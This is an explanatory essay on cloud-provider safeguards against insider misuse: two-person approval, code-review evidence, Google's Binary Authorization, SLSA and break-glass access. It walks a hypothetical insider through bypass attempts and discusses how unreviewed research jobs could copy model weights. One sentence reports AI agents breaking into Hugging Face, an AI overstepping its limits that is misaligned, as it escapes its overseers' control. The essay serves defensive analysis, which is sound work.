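Barrett and colleagues report all of these results except 3FA's effect on a single compromised workstation, which follows from its effect on a fleet. "Stops" is accurate only if people read what they confirm, which they may not.

They recommend combining the two controls for very risky operations, with the requester confirming on a phone and a second person approving through an ordinary web page. This should defeat a malicious insider or a compromised fleet, but it could still fail against an insider who has also compromised a colleague's workstation. For example, Mara could confirm the command on her own phone and then approve it from Jonas's browser. Requiring Jonas to use a phone as well would prevent this but add a step.

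### Choosing an independent approver

Mara's teammates are the people most likely to understand her request. Beekley and Bird said that an SRE on their team usually asks a teammate for approval. But teammates may be friends, and they regularly need each other's approval, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar tension in choosing access auditors, who need enough context to understand an action but may be close to the person who took it. A security officer in another department would be harder for Mara to persuade, but might not know what moving traffic between clusters does.

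Whoever controls the list of approvers can bypass two-person approval. In JIT Groups, a tool for granting temporary access, administrators write a policy for each group. A sample policy in *JIT Groups, or what's next for the JIT Access project* (2024) lets a user called Ann join a group of server administrators without anyone's approval. That may suit some companies, but it lets Ann get access on her own even though the tool supports approvals. In AWS, once an approval team is active, the team must approve any change to its members or threshold. Without that rule, an administrator could add a friend to the team and lower the threshold to one.

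Letting requesters pick their approver is convenient but risky, because they can always ask the colleague who checks requests least carefully. JIT Access, an earlier tool that Google published for its cloud customers, works this way. According to Google Cloud's *Multi-party approval*, the requester chooses from a list of colleagues eligible for the same role, and one approval is enough.

AWS's product emails the whole team of approvers, so the requester can't choose who reviews her request. If only one approval is required, though, the first person to approve decides, and that might be whoever reads least carefully. Requiring two approvals would at least mean that one careless approver isn't enough. NIST suggests that organisations consider rotating approvers to reduce the risk of collusion, since an accomplice is less useful if he is only sometimes the approver. These products are for customers,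 so they illustrate the choices but don't show how Google or Amazon sets up approval for its own engineers.

A senior engineer may press a junior colleague to approve a request, or may expect to be exempt from approval. Adkins, Valchev and colleagues argue in *Building a Culture of Security and Reliability* that nobody should be exempt, so even the owner of a system needs someone else's approval to log in to it. They advise companies to write down when approvers should grant access and when they might refuse, so that an approver can point to the policy and a refusal seems less personal. An approver who doesn't understand a request should be able to decline it or pass it to someone who does.

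Sometimes an approver will still feel unable to refuse on the spot, so Barrett and colleagues suggest letting that person refer the approval to a security or investigations team afterwards. An independent auditor can also review all approvals of a certain type, or a percentage of them. Neither measure prevents the access, but a manager who pressures a subordinate would risk discovery.

AWS treats an unanswered request as refused, which may help a little because a reluctant approver can refuse by not replying. Ignoring requests won't work for long, though, since AWS records each response and classes anyone who ignores two or more requests as inactive.

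Much of this is advice from Google's engineers, and Adkins and colleagues admit that Google doesn't always get its culture right. How often approvers refuse requests would be more direct evidence, although a low rate might only mean that engineers seldom send bad requests.

### The cost of waiting

Multi-party authorization (MPA) can make an outage last longer. If the engineer who must approve a fix is asleep, customers keep getting errors until that engineer wakes up. NIST tells organisations to consider this risk where public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response.

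Approvers may also be on holiday or have left the company. Microsoft's customer guide *Approve activation requests for group members and owners* recommends at least two approvers for each group. If nobody approves a request within 24 hours, the engineer has to submit a new one. AWS lets customers send their approvers a test request, and its *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) recommends doing so every 90 days.

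At Google, the wait for approval can be short. Beekley and Bird gave the example of an SRE who needs to move traffic away from a failing region, and said of the approval, "It takes a minute." This is one speaker's estimate, but it is plausible for a team with two people on call at a time, which Czapiński and Wolafka assume a healthy team has. A small company with one engineer on call would have to wake a second person to approve the change.

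Czapiński and Wolafka defend the delay by comparing approval to code review. Engineers already wait for a colleague to check their code, they argue, so they can also wait for one to check their changes to production. This is a fair point about routine work, but it is less persuasive about outages, which are more urgent than most code changes.

Adkins and colleagues call it a myth that better security has to create friction. They cite Google's introduction of security keys, which users found much easier than typing one-time passwords. But approval usually adds a step rather than replacing a more annoying one, as the keys did. Barrett and colleagues, writing in the same book, accept that multi-party authorization (MPA) can reduce productivity, especially when people have to wait.

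Requiring approval slows engineers down, and the more convincing replies to this objection are ways to limit the delay. Google lets harmless commands run without approval, and it can spread the work of approving among peers so that nobody waits for a busy central team. For example, when employees want to install unfamiliar software, they can use a system called Upvote, which approves some programs automatically and sends others to a set number of colleagues for approval.

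MPA can even save time in an emergency. Barrett and colleagues point out that an engineer with a second person's approval can make an urgent change directly, without depending on the version control and code review systems. The alternatives are to wait for those systems or let engineers make such changes alone.

A company can also introduce the rules gradually. Adkins and colleagues suggest making justifications optional at first, so that engineers who enter a bad one get a detailed error message but keep their access. Once most engineers are entering them correctly, the system can start denying access to those who don't.

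Engineers also lose time when a system refuses a request and they can't tell why. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the refusal message include a token, which the engineer can use to request temporary access or give to the security team for diagnosis. For a more privileged engineer, the message could also name the group she needs to join. They advise against explaining too much, because an attacker could use the details to reconstruct the policy and write a request that gets through.

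## What a second person can and cannot catch

Jonas's approval takes time, so it is worth having only if it makes harm less likely. The usual assumption is that he will recognise a harmful request and refuse it, but he can help even if he notices nothing. Three of the benefits that Barrett and colleagues list for multi-party authorization work in quite different ways:

- Deterrence: Mara never asks to read the merger agreement, because she expects a colleague to see the request.
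- Detection: she asks, and Jonas notices that her command would read a customer's file.
- A lasting record: Jonas approves the command, but the log keeps both names and the command itself, so investigators can later work out what happened.

Deterrence can't prevent a typing mistake, because the engineer doesn't know she is making one. It is also weaker against a thief using an engineer's account, since the record names the engineer instead of the thief. Detection could work in all these cases, so the value of a second person depends heavily on how well approvers spot problems.

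Detection is also the easiest of the three to measure, because researchers can hide a flaw in a piece of work and count the reviewers who find it. Deterrence is harder to measure because an insider who decides against misusing their access leaves nothing to count. The case for deterrence is mostly common sense, since an employee can lose her job over a request with her name on it. That is plausible, but there seems to be no good estimate of how many people it stops.

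### Experiments with planted flaws

The best experiments come from code review. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing staff holidays, without mentioning security. Eighty of them got code with a textbook flaw, SQL injection, which lets an outsider slip commands to a database through an ordinary input. The other 66 got code that failed to reject a negative number that would benefit the user.

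In the first review, 52 of the 80 (65%) found the textbook flaw, but only 14 of the 66 (21%) found the missing check. The researchers then told participants that the code had a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and let those who had missed it look again. This time, 13 more found the textbook flaw and 7 more found the missing check, which left 45 of the 66 who never found the missing check.

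A second experiment tested what happens when reviewers know from the start that they should look for security problems. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, gave 150 people 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two planted flaws. It could write a user's unencrypted password to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an algorithm long known to be weak. The groups differed only in their instructions:

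| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security (33 people) | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems (41 people) | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, plus a 22-item checklist (35 people) | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, plus a 7-item checklist tailored to the code (41 people) | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

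The checklists made no significant difference, but the instruction made a large one. The paper's headline result is that the instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but this is a ratio of odds, which is larger than the ratio of probabilities. Counting both flaws together, reviewers without the instruction found 12% of the vulnerabilities and all other reviewers found 54%, about four and a half times as many.

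Many of the people who missed a flaw had been looking at something else, such as the structure of the code, and others didn't know enough to spot it. Three in the uninstructed group said that finding the weak algorithm wasn't their job, and one wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment."

These percentages don't apply directly to production approvals. The participants were volunteers who were reviewing unfamiliar code and faced no consequences for missing something. Jonas knows the file store and would have to answer for his decision. He may also have only one command to read instead of 160 lines of code. But he may spend only a minute on it. The researchers also planted ordinary mistakes, whereas a malicious engineer would try to make a request look innocent.

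The effect of attention probably carries over better to approvals. An approver who is thinking about whether a command will fix the outage may not think about whose data it exposes. A provider could easily add that question to the approval screen. But the participants in the experiment saw their instruction only once, and the question might not work as well on an approver's five-hundredth request.

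### Evidence from a project with mandatory review

In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied real reviews in Chromium OS, an open-source operating system led by Google. The project requires review of every change, so its working conditions are closer to a large cloud provider's than those of an online experiment are. From about 405,000 reviews, they identified 516 that caught a security defect and compared them with 374 that had let one through. They collected the two groups separately, so the detection rate can't be calculated from these counts.

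Reviewers were more likely to catch a defect they could see within a few lines of code than one that required understanding a larger part of the system, such as how it manages logins. This supports the preference for approving a specific command over membership of a role, since Jonas can judge a command from what is in front of him.

Reviews that took longer caught more, as did reviews between two people who had often reviewed each other's work. Familiarity seems to help catch honest mistakes, which made up most of Paul and colleagues' data, so choosing a friendly teammate as approver may not always weaken a review. But a teammate could still be too trusting of someone who is dishonest.

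Whether more reviewers would help is less clear. *SeRe* (2026), a paper on security-related code review, summarises a study of 3,126 open-source projects in which thorough review was associated with fewer vulnerabilities, but the number of reviewers had little effect. Braz and colleagues cite other studies that found a benefit from more reviewers, and a Chromium study that contradicts those findings.

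### Two attacks on open-source projects

Researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether the volunteers and company engineers who maintain the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, would accept deliberately faulty code. The project's timeline, quoted in a mailing-list reply by the kernel developer Pavel Machek (2021), shows that the researchers sent their five patches (proposed changes) under false identities in August 2020. People usually date the experiment to 2021, when it caused a public row.

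Three of the five patches had real bugs, and the maintainers accepted none of those three, though not always because of the bugs, according to an LWN account in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board concluded that the invalid patches had been "caught, or ignored" and that review had worked as intended, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*.

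A maintainer who ignores a patch keeps it out of the kernel without detecting anything wrong with it. Maintainers can leave a stranger's patch unanswered for months with little consequence, but Jonas can't do that to a colleague whose customers are getting errors. Three patches are also a very small sample. If maintainers accepted half of all such patches, they would still reject three in a row one time in eight.

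The maintainers also made the opposite mistake, taking honest patches for malicious ones. In April 2021 a senior kernel developer announced that patches from the University of Minnesota had been submitted in bad faith. The university apologised for the experiment, which it called "inappropriately designed". The board later judged that the recent patches were honest, if poor. Reviewers can often tell that a change is bad but not whether its author is malicious.

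The kernel's change history let developers find the university's accepted patches and check them again. The board thanked 85 people for this work, according to a reader's comment on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). The developers found that some patches submitted in good faith had passed review despite being wrong. The history let them repair the damage after a lot of work, but such a record can't undo a theft of data.

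In the xz Utils case, the attacker gained the trust of the person who would have had to reject the malicious code. Xz Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, and one volunteer had long maintained it. Someone using the name Jia Tan started contributing in 2021 and became a fellow maintainer who could publish releases. The releases of February and March 2024 contained a backdoor. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it while investigating oddly slow logins on a test machine, and reported it on a public security mailing list on 29 March. The backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux distributions, but hardly any systems in normal use.

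Nobody else had to approve Jia Tan's releases, so the xz backdoor wasn't much of a test of two-person approval. It does show how much can go wrong when a trusted person no longer needs approval. A large cloud provider knows who its employees are and can keep requiring approval however senior they become. But an engineer who has done good work for two years will also have earned her colleagues' trust, so they may read her requests less carefully.

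Some evidence suggests that people judge work partly by its author. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between pairs of security fixes, all written by AI. They then told participants, falsely, that a human had written one fix in each pair. Some switched to the supposedly human fix, but most ignored the information. Knowing and liking the author could have a larger effect, but the experiment didn't test that.

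Software can catch some of what people miss. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) describes Lily, a tool that uses fuzzing, or running a program on large numbers of generated inputs. On 63 backdoored changes and releases across 13 programs, Lily found the backdoor in 90% of runs on individual changes and 83% of runs on releases. Those rates are higher than any group of people achieved in the two Braz experiments, but the task was different. Lily needs a program it can run repeatedly, and it can't judge whether Mara has a good reason to read a file.

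### Microsoft's digital escorts

Jonas at least understands the file store. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for nearly a decade relied on people who often couldn't understand the work they were watching. Microsoft used engineers in China, among other places, to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department, which requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents. To satisfy this rule, the engineers worked through Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts.

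When a foreign engineer filed a ticket, an escort picked it up and met the engineer on a video call. The engineer sent commands, which the escort copied into the government's system. The escort had more control than an ordinary approver, because no command ran until the escort entered it. But one contractor's job advert, with pay starting at $18 an hour, listed a clearance as the main requirement and technical skills only as preferred. One escort, who spoke anonymously, said "we really can't tell" whether the engineers' work is malicious.

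Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, gave ProPublica an example much like Mara's fix-storage script. If an engineer ran a malicious script whose name suggested that it fixed servers, he said, the escorts "would have no idea". He also said that the arrangement provided "a recording and a witness", and that an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems. So he was defending it for its record and perhaps its deterrence, not for detection. The anonymous escort was sure that someone would eventually catch a malicious update, but didn't know whether they would catch it before it did damage.

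Microsoft replied that its global workers had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received specific training, and that it had other safeguards, including automated code reviews. It also said that a Microsoft employee in the US reviewed requests for safety through an internal process called Lockbox, but it declined to explain how. The contractor said it assessed candidates' technical skills and trained them.

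Microsoft also said it had disclosed the arrangement to the government. ProPublica later obtained a security plan Microsoft had submitted, which didn't mention foreign engineers or operations in China. Microsoft announced in July 2025 that it would stop using China-based engineers for Defense Department cloud systems. In August the Pentagon sent the company a "letter of concern" and opened an investigation into whether any of the engineers had compromised national security, according to ProPublica.

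ProPublica didn't find that any escorted engineer had carried out an attack, and much of its evidence about the escorts' abilities comes from a few people, some of them anonymous. The arrangement was also unusual, since an SRE who approves a teammate's request will normally know far more than these escorts did. Still, it happened at a hyperscaler, and it shows that a company can route every command through a second person who isn't able to judge it. Adkins and colleagues warn that review isn't a sufficient control if the reviewer doesn't know what to look for. They suggest that new reviewers start as apprentices, with an experienced reviewer checking the same changes.

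### Can a second guard make things worse?

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear safety, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to a nuclear site can make it less secure, for three reasons. Guards can fail together, and each new guard is one more person who might help a thief. Guards may also do less because they expect the others to do the work, which Sagan called social shirking. And managers who feel better protected may take bigger risks.

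Adding another potential traitor is less dangerous for production approvals than for armed guards. A guard often has access to what he is guarding, so he could misuse it alone. Jonas gets no access by approving Mara's request, and he needs an approver to get any himself. The rule also means that Mara can't misuse her access without an approver who colludes with her or fails to notice the misuse.

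A longer list of possible approvers makes it easier for an engineer to find one who would let a harmful request through. Suppose each colleague has a 1% chance of being such a person. With one possible approver, the engineer has a 1% chance of success. With 13 to choose from, the chance that at least one would let the request through is 1 − 0.99¹³, or about 12%. With 100, it is 63%. The 1% is made up, and the engineer would have to know whom to ask, since a wrong guess might expose them. But the calculation strengthens the case against letting requesters pick their approver.

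Requiring two approvals instead of one would help if approvers missed things independently. If each had a 21% chance of noticing a problem, like the uninstructed reviewers of the weak algorithm, at least one of the two would notice it 38% of the time. But if both miss it because neither is thinking about security, the second approval adds almost nothing.

Reviewers may also shirk. The one who assumed that someone else would assess security was doing roughly what Sagan describes. The requester can also become careless, because she expects the approver to catch her mistakes. If approvers catch 20% of mistakes, the benefit disappears once engineers make 25% more of them (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). Nobody seems to have measured whether production approvals have this effect. Such carelessness matters mainly for accidents, because deliberate harm doesn't come from relying on an approver.

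The digital escorts fit Sagan's third reason best. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who proposed them to the government, told ProPublica that hiring enough US citizens to do the work directly would have cost too much, and that escorts were "the path of least resistance". If that is right, the escorts let Microsoft use engineers whom the rules would otherwise have barred from the work. A provider could make the same mistake by keeping a dangerous command because a second person has to approve it, instead of replacing it with a safer tool.

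### Approval as a habit

An approver who grants requests all day may stop reading them. Barrett and colleagues warn that audits can turn into "rubber stamps", but they give no data. The large cloud providers don't appear to publish how often approvers refuse requests or how long they spend on each one.

The closest evidence is from Chromium OS, where Paul and colleagues were surprised to find that developers who had done more reviews in total were more likely to miss security defects. Fatigue could explain this, but so could other things, such as that projects may give their most experienced reviewers the changes in which defects are hardest to see. The finding is also about total reviews, not how many a developer had done that day.

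Even a conscientious approver would have trouble staying alert, because harmful requests are presumably very rare. Suppose an approver handles 20 requests a week, or about 1,000 a year, and one in 10,000 is harmful. He would see a harmful request once every ten years on average. If he approved everything without reading it, he would be right 99.99% of the time and would see no sign in his daily work that he had stopped checking.

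Letting harmless commands run without approval, as Google does, leaves approvers with fewer requests and more reason to read each one. A provider could also test its approvers by occasionally sending them requests they should refuse, set up so that approving one has no effect. This would repeat the Braz experiments with real approvers in their normal work and give a detection rate that applies to production. After what happened with the Linux kernel, it would be wise to tell approvers beforehand that such tests take place.

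## Binary authorization: letting only reviewed software act for a service

Jonas can refuse only the requests that reach him. Even if Mara's employer has closed the administrative route, she can still go through the software supply chain by releasing a version of the file store that copies the merger agreement for her. If the release needs Jonas's approval, he sees a request to deploy a certain version, but he can't judge the code from a version number.

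So the employer has to check the program as well as the person. Google does this with Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), which stops a job from running under a service's identity unless the job's code and settings meet that service's policy. According to Google's *Introducing SLSA, an End-to-End Framework for Supply Chain Integrity* (2021), the company had used BAB for more than eight years by then. In 2019, Google described the aim as moving from trusting an identity, and everyone who can act as it, to trusting "a specific piece of reviewed code".

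### From a code change to a set of credentials

Suppose Mara has an honest improvement to make to the file store. By Google's account of BAB, last updated in May 2024, the change reaches production like this:

1. Mara sends the change for review. At least one other engineer must approve it, and the approval has to include the file store's owners.
2. She submits the approved change to the central repository that holds most of Google's source code.
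3. The build system turns the source code into a program. It works in a locked-down environment, separate from the employees who request builds, and signs a provenance record of what went into the program.
4. The system packages the program into a container image.
5. Mara asks Borg to start a job from that image as filestore-prod. Her request includes the job's configuration, such as the flags that switch features on or off.
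6. Borg Prime, Borg's central controller, queries BAB, which compares the job with filestore-prod's policy.
7. If the job passes, Borg Prime issues it a certificate, the credentials it needs to act as filestore-prod, and starts it.

The system checks the program before issuing it a certificate, even though Mara has permission to deploy the file store. If she ran a rejected program on her own workstation instead, it would have no certificate, so other services would refuse its requests.

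The check works only if every deployment goes through the controller. Otherwise an attacker could skip it by sending a job straight to a machine. Spradlin and colleagues call a place that every deployment must go through a choke point. Their example uses Kubernetes, an open-source system that does a similar job to Borg. In it, machines accept work only from the cluster's controller.

Every service on Borg must have a policy, which its owners write. The policy is code, so changing it requires a review. Mara therefore can't loosen filestore-prod's policy on her own and then deploy whatever she likes.

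### What a provenance record proves

The provenance record lists the program's sources and dependencies, the settings of the build, and a cryptographic hash of the result. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and changing even one byte of the file produces a different one. Spradlin and colleagues describe three checks for any system that relies on such records:

- The signature on the record is genuine.
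- The hash in the record matches the program.
- The details in the record satisfy the policy.

Without the hash check, an attacker could attach a good record to a bad program.

All of this depends on the build system keeping accurate records, which is hard to ensure because builds usually run commands that engineers have written. Mara could write one that looks for the signing key or puts a false source location in the record. To prevent this, a trusted program starts the build and signs the record, while the engineers' commands run in a separate environment that can't access the key.

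A subtler way to change a program is through the compiler's options. GCC, a widely used compiler, has an option that lets whoever starts the build replace names in the source code with other text. The record would still list clean source code, but the resulting program could behave quite differently. The policy therefore has to cover the choice of compiler and its options. In a hermetic build, the source code declares every input in advance, including the compiler, so reviewers can see them all.

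Google relies on its own trusted build service. Anyone who doubts a build service could repeat the build and compare the results bit by bit, but builds often take minutes or hours, and a system like Borg may need to decide within milliseconds whether to start a job.

Google's first design also had a problem with how it looked up provenance. The build system stored provenance records in a database, and the policy engine looked them up by the file's hash. Many builds output an empty file, and all empty files have the same hash, so the database held millions of records for that one hash. An engineer with a blocked deployment might learn only that none of 497,129 records met the policy. Spradlin and colleagues now recommend sending the provenance record along with the program.

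The remaining risk is the people who run these systems, because someone who controls the build service or BAB can make a bad program look good. Google says it places "strict automated requirements and additional manual controls" on the systems that enforce BAB, but doesn't describe them. *Software Supply Chain Integrity*, which Brewer submitted to NIST on Google's behalf, explains the general approach of trusting a few well-protected platforms instead of many users and requiring multi-party authorization for the platforms' administrators. BAB thus depends on two-person approval for both the code and the systems that check it.

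### Attempts to copy the merger agreement

Assume filestore-prod has Google's default policy and BAB blocks any job that violates it. Mara wants to run a job as filestore-prod to send herself the merger agreement.

She could write a copying program in her own workspace and have the official build system build it without submitting the code. The build would succeed and its provenance would be genuine, but BAB would reject the job because the source location recorded in the provenance isn't the one in the central repository that the policy requires.

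She could change only the program's flags, for instance to switch on a debugging feature that exposes files. The default policy requires configuration to go through the same review and submission as code, so BAB rejects this job too. Spradlin and colleagues caution that engineers can't treat all configuration as code, and that settings that change after a job starts often need a separate approval system.

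Mara could modify the approved program's binary, the file that the machine runs. Its hash would then no longer match the one in the provenance record, and she can't sign a new record without the build system's key. BAB would catch the change only before the job starts, so it still depends on Mara having no shell she could use to alter the program later.

Or she could get the copying code reviewed. She submits a change that speeds up file previews but also saves copies of some previews where she can read them. A colleague approves it. The code is now in the right place, the build is clean and the flags are the usual ones, so the job passes every check and receives its certificate.

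BAB can establish that someone reviewed the code, but not that the reviewer understood it, and reviewers often miss even ordinary planted flaws. The SLSA standard has the same gap. The threats it lists as not currently addressed include reviewers who are tricked by the author, who collude, or who approve without looking.

Mara is still worse off than she was without BAB. She has to write malicious code that looks innocent to a colleague who knows the file store, then leave it in a repository under her own name. If anyone becomes suspicious, they can use the provenance to trace the running program to her change and to the person who approved it, although she may already have the agreement by then.

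She could also try deploying an old release. Reviewers approved it and its provenance is valid, but it may contain a security hole that her colleagues have since fixed and that she knows how to exploit. Spradlin and colleagues suggest requiring that code be recent, or that it have passed a security scan within a set number of days. Google doesn't list either rule among BAB's defaults, though a service's owners could presumably add one.

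Finally, she could run her copying program under a test identity, since Google applies fewer controls to test and development jobs that lack access to sensitive data. The program would start, but the file store would deny it access to the agreement. This protection fails if someone has carelessly given the test identity access to real files. To guard against this, owners can require any job that reads their data to meet particular BAB requirements, whatever identity it runs under.

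### Auditable, submitted and reviewed

BAB's default policy distinguishes between auditable, submitted and reviewed code. Code is *auditable* if Google can trace the running program back to human-readable source code, which Google keeps for at least 18 months even if nobody submitted it. Code is *submitted* if it was built from a specified location in the central repository, and *reviewed* if another engineer approved it.

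If filestore-prod's policy required only auditable code, Mara's unsubmitted copying program would have run, though investigators could have read it later to see how she took the agreement. The default policy also requires the code to be submitted, which Google says "generally implies" a code review. The word "generally" allows for exceptions, which Google doesn't describe.

BAB applies a policy in two ways. Deploy-time enforcement blocks a job that breaks the rules when it tries to start. Continuous verification checks jobs that have already started, whether or not BAB checked them at the start, and notifies the service's owners of any that don't comply. It runs at least once a day, and is useful when a policy becomes stricter while old jobs are still running or when an engineer has used the emergency override to start a job.

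In rare cases, a service with a good enough reason can opt out of deploy-time enforcement and rely on continuous verification alone. A bad job could then run for up to a day before verification detected it, long enough to copy a file. The alert would go to the service's owners, who might include an SRE like Mara.

Google started with monitoring. Lees and Chuvakin (2025), in *How Google Does It*, write that this let teams find problems without interrupting production, but left operations staff spending more time fixing problems than preventing them. New projects now typically monitor only briefly to check the rules before they start blocking. The article moves between Google's internal practice and Binary Authorization, a similar product for its cloud customers, so it may not closely describe every team on Borg.

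### Services and code that get less checking

Google has described BAB's reach differently over time. In 2021 it called BAB mandatory for all its production workloads. In May 2024 it said that BAB applies to all services on Borg, while in a paper the following month it said that "the majority" of production workloads run verifiably built, peer-reviewed code under BAB.

These statements can all be true because a service can have a BAB policy that requires very little. A policy may require only auditable code, or turn BAB off entirely, if the service has no access to sensitive data or, in rare circumstances, has an approved exception. Customers therefore learn little from hearing that a service "has BAB" unless they know its policy. Google says some products, including Filestore (file storage) and Cloud SQL (databases), use the highest levels of BAB, but it doesn't publish the share of services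 with weaker policies or exceptions.

Code from outside the company gets weaker review even when BAB is fully on. When Google's engineers import open-source code, they check that the import is appropriate, for example that it is the latest version, but they often don't review each change the outside developers made. In the xz Utils case, the latest version contained the backdoor, so this check would not have helped. BAB would still record which version went into the program, which would make it quick to find every service that used it.

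### Why machine-learning code is a harder case

Google says that human review before deployment doesn't suit iterative development of machine-learning code or high-frequency data analysis. A researcher may try many small variations of a training program in a day, and waiting for a colleague to read each one would take up much of that day. Google says it has other controls to compensate for the missing review, but it doesn't say what they are.

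This exception matters because the code may need to read a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further, starts from its weights, so the job must have access to them. Mara's most promising way to steal the merger agreement was to get the copying code past a reviewer. A researcher whose experiments run without review could copy the weights without that step.

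It is unclear how far this applies to Google's valuable models. *Workload Security Rings* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2023) gives fine-tuning as an example of work that would always run without BAB's guarantees. Google's June 2024 paper says the exempt experiments have no sensitive data, and gives the example of encoding data that is already public. Google also requires BAB for any identity with access to user data or "any other sensitive information". The weights of an unreleased model ought to count as sensitive, but Google doesn't say whether they do.

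Google has also extended BAB's ideas to AI models. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) treats a model as a combination of code and weights, and proposes signed provenance that records how a developer made it. This would help reveal whether someone had replaced a model with a doctored one, but it wouldn't stop anyone from copying the original. The paper leaves confidentiality to later work.

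OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes in more detail how a company can protect weights while researchers change their code quickly. At OpenAI, according to the paper, several people must approve access to the storage that holds sensitive weights, and the research network blocks outgoing traffic except to listed destinations. If a researcher's unreviewed job read the weights, it could send them only to a listed destination, and the researcher would then need a way to retrieve the copy from there. OpenAI allows exceptions to its controls when research requires them, with compensating measures.

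AI models now write some of the unreviewed code used in AI research. After its AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that research jobs running model-written or other untrusted code must have stronger isolation. A significant number of jobs were still on hold at the time because they didn't yet meet the new rules. Isolation lets teams run code that hasn't been reviewed, but adding it later can delay their work.

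### Keeping unchecked software away from sensitive machines

Google also has to isolate unchecked jobs, because Borg runs many programs on the same machine. By default, the containers on a machine share its operating system, which separates them less strongly than virtual machines would. Mara could start an unreviewed program under a harmless test identity and wait for Borg to put it on the same machine as the file store. If the program then exploited a flaw in the operating system to take control of the machine, it could take over the file store and its certificate.

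To prevent this, Google sorts its software into *workload security rings*, which determine the machines each program can run on:

| Ring | What it contains | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | Services critical to Google's security, such as identity management | Machines reserved for this ring |
| Sensitive | Services that have access to customer data or could cause widespread outages | Production machines |
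| Hardened | Less critical software that has adopted BAB or runs in a sandbox | Production or development machines |
| Unhardened | Everything else, including untrusted code | Development machines |

A sandbox limits what a program can do to the machine. It can reduce the program's efficiency by a double-digit percentage, so Google prefers not to sandbox everything. A sandbox is also not enough for the sensitive ring. The file store must use BAB because Google needs to know that it behaves correctly, as well as that it won't harm its neighbours.

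The file store belongs in the sensitive ring, and Mara's test program is unhardened, so the two should never share a machine. Only hardened programs can run on both production and development machines. They use spare capacity that strict separation would waste, and Czapiński and Wolafka suggest moving machines between the two groups about once a week as demand changes. On a development machine, Mara's program might take over a hardened program running beside it. But hardened programs can't start jobs on other machines, so she couldn't use that program to reach the production machines.

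Engineers can temporarily lift the separation if one group of machines runs short of capacity and there is a risk of an outage. Czapiński and Wolafka acknowledge that this makes it easier for an attacker to move between rings.

The rings protect data only from programs that have no permission to read it. If an unreviewed training job can legitimately read a model's weights, keeping the job away from the file store does not make the weights any safer.

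### From Google's internal check to a public standard

Google proposed SLSA in 2021 as a public framework based on BAB. Google writes and builds its own code and controls the machines that run it, so BAB can block a program from starting. Elsewhere, people often run software that strangers wrote and built. SLSA therefore specifies what evidence should accompany software and how users can check it, though this protects only users who reject software that lacks the evidence.

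SLSA's first proposal had four levels, and only the highest required two-person review of every change, according to its *Requirements* from that stage. Version 1.0, released in 2023, kept roughly the build and provenance requirements of the lower three levels and postponed the rest, including the rules for source code, according to SLSA. From then until late 2025, a program could reach the highest level in the current version even if only its author had read the code.

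The delay came from a disagreement about whether to require review. Large companies often introduce two-person review early, while a project with a single maintainer may have nobody to provide it. SLSA (2025) describes how, that April, three contributors revived the idea, arguing that two-person review was the strongest control against many ways of tampering with source code. They required it only at the highest level for source code, so that small projects could still reach the lower levels.

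Version 1.2 of SLSA, released in November 2025, adopted this arrangement. At Source Level 4, two trusted people must agree to each change to a protected branch, the line of code from which releases come. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, but lets an organisation give a *trusted robot* permanent permission to make changes that two people haven't reviewed, provided no single person can influence the robot. SLSA's examples include Dependabot, a tool that updates a project's outside dependencies. Google's own review is also weakest for outside dependencies.

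The same version's catalogue of threats recommends two-person review for all changes, "even changes authored by robots". A project can therefore reach Source Level 4 without following that advice. The labels that software uses to report a project's source level also run only from 0 to 3, which looks like an oversight.

SLSA now grades source code and builds separately, so a claim that a program meets "SLSA Level 3" is ambiguous unless it specifies which one. A program can have a high build level even if only one person has seen its source code. Neither grade covers the program's dependencies, which have levels of their own. As of November 2026, SLSA's contributors were still drafting further rules for how organisations bring in outside code and for detecting tampering with the machines that run builds.

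## Break-glass exceptions: access when the controls themselves fail

Mara's employer now requires a colleague's approval for risky commands and runs only reviewed software. Both rules depend on systems that can fail. If the approval service goes down during an outage, Jonas can't approve Mara's fix even if he is sitting beside her. If BAB fails, nobody can deploy a repaired file store. Google therefore keeps emergency routes around its controls, which engineers call *break-glass* after the fire alarms that people set off by breaking a pane of glass.

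Barrett and colleagues define break-glass strictly, as a mechanism that bypasses the authorisation system completely. Their example is a bad update that makes the system refuse legitimate requests on a large scale, so engineers have to bypass the system to repair it. But they also use the term for emergency requests that a colleague still has to approve. A customer who hears that a provider has "audited break-glass access" can't tell from the phrase whether one engineer can use it alone.

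### What each emergency route bypasses

Google has described at least four routes, which differ in how much protection remains:

| Route | Who can use it | What it bypasses | What Google records | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
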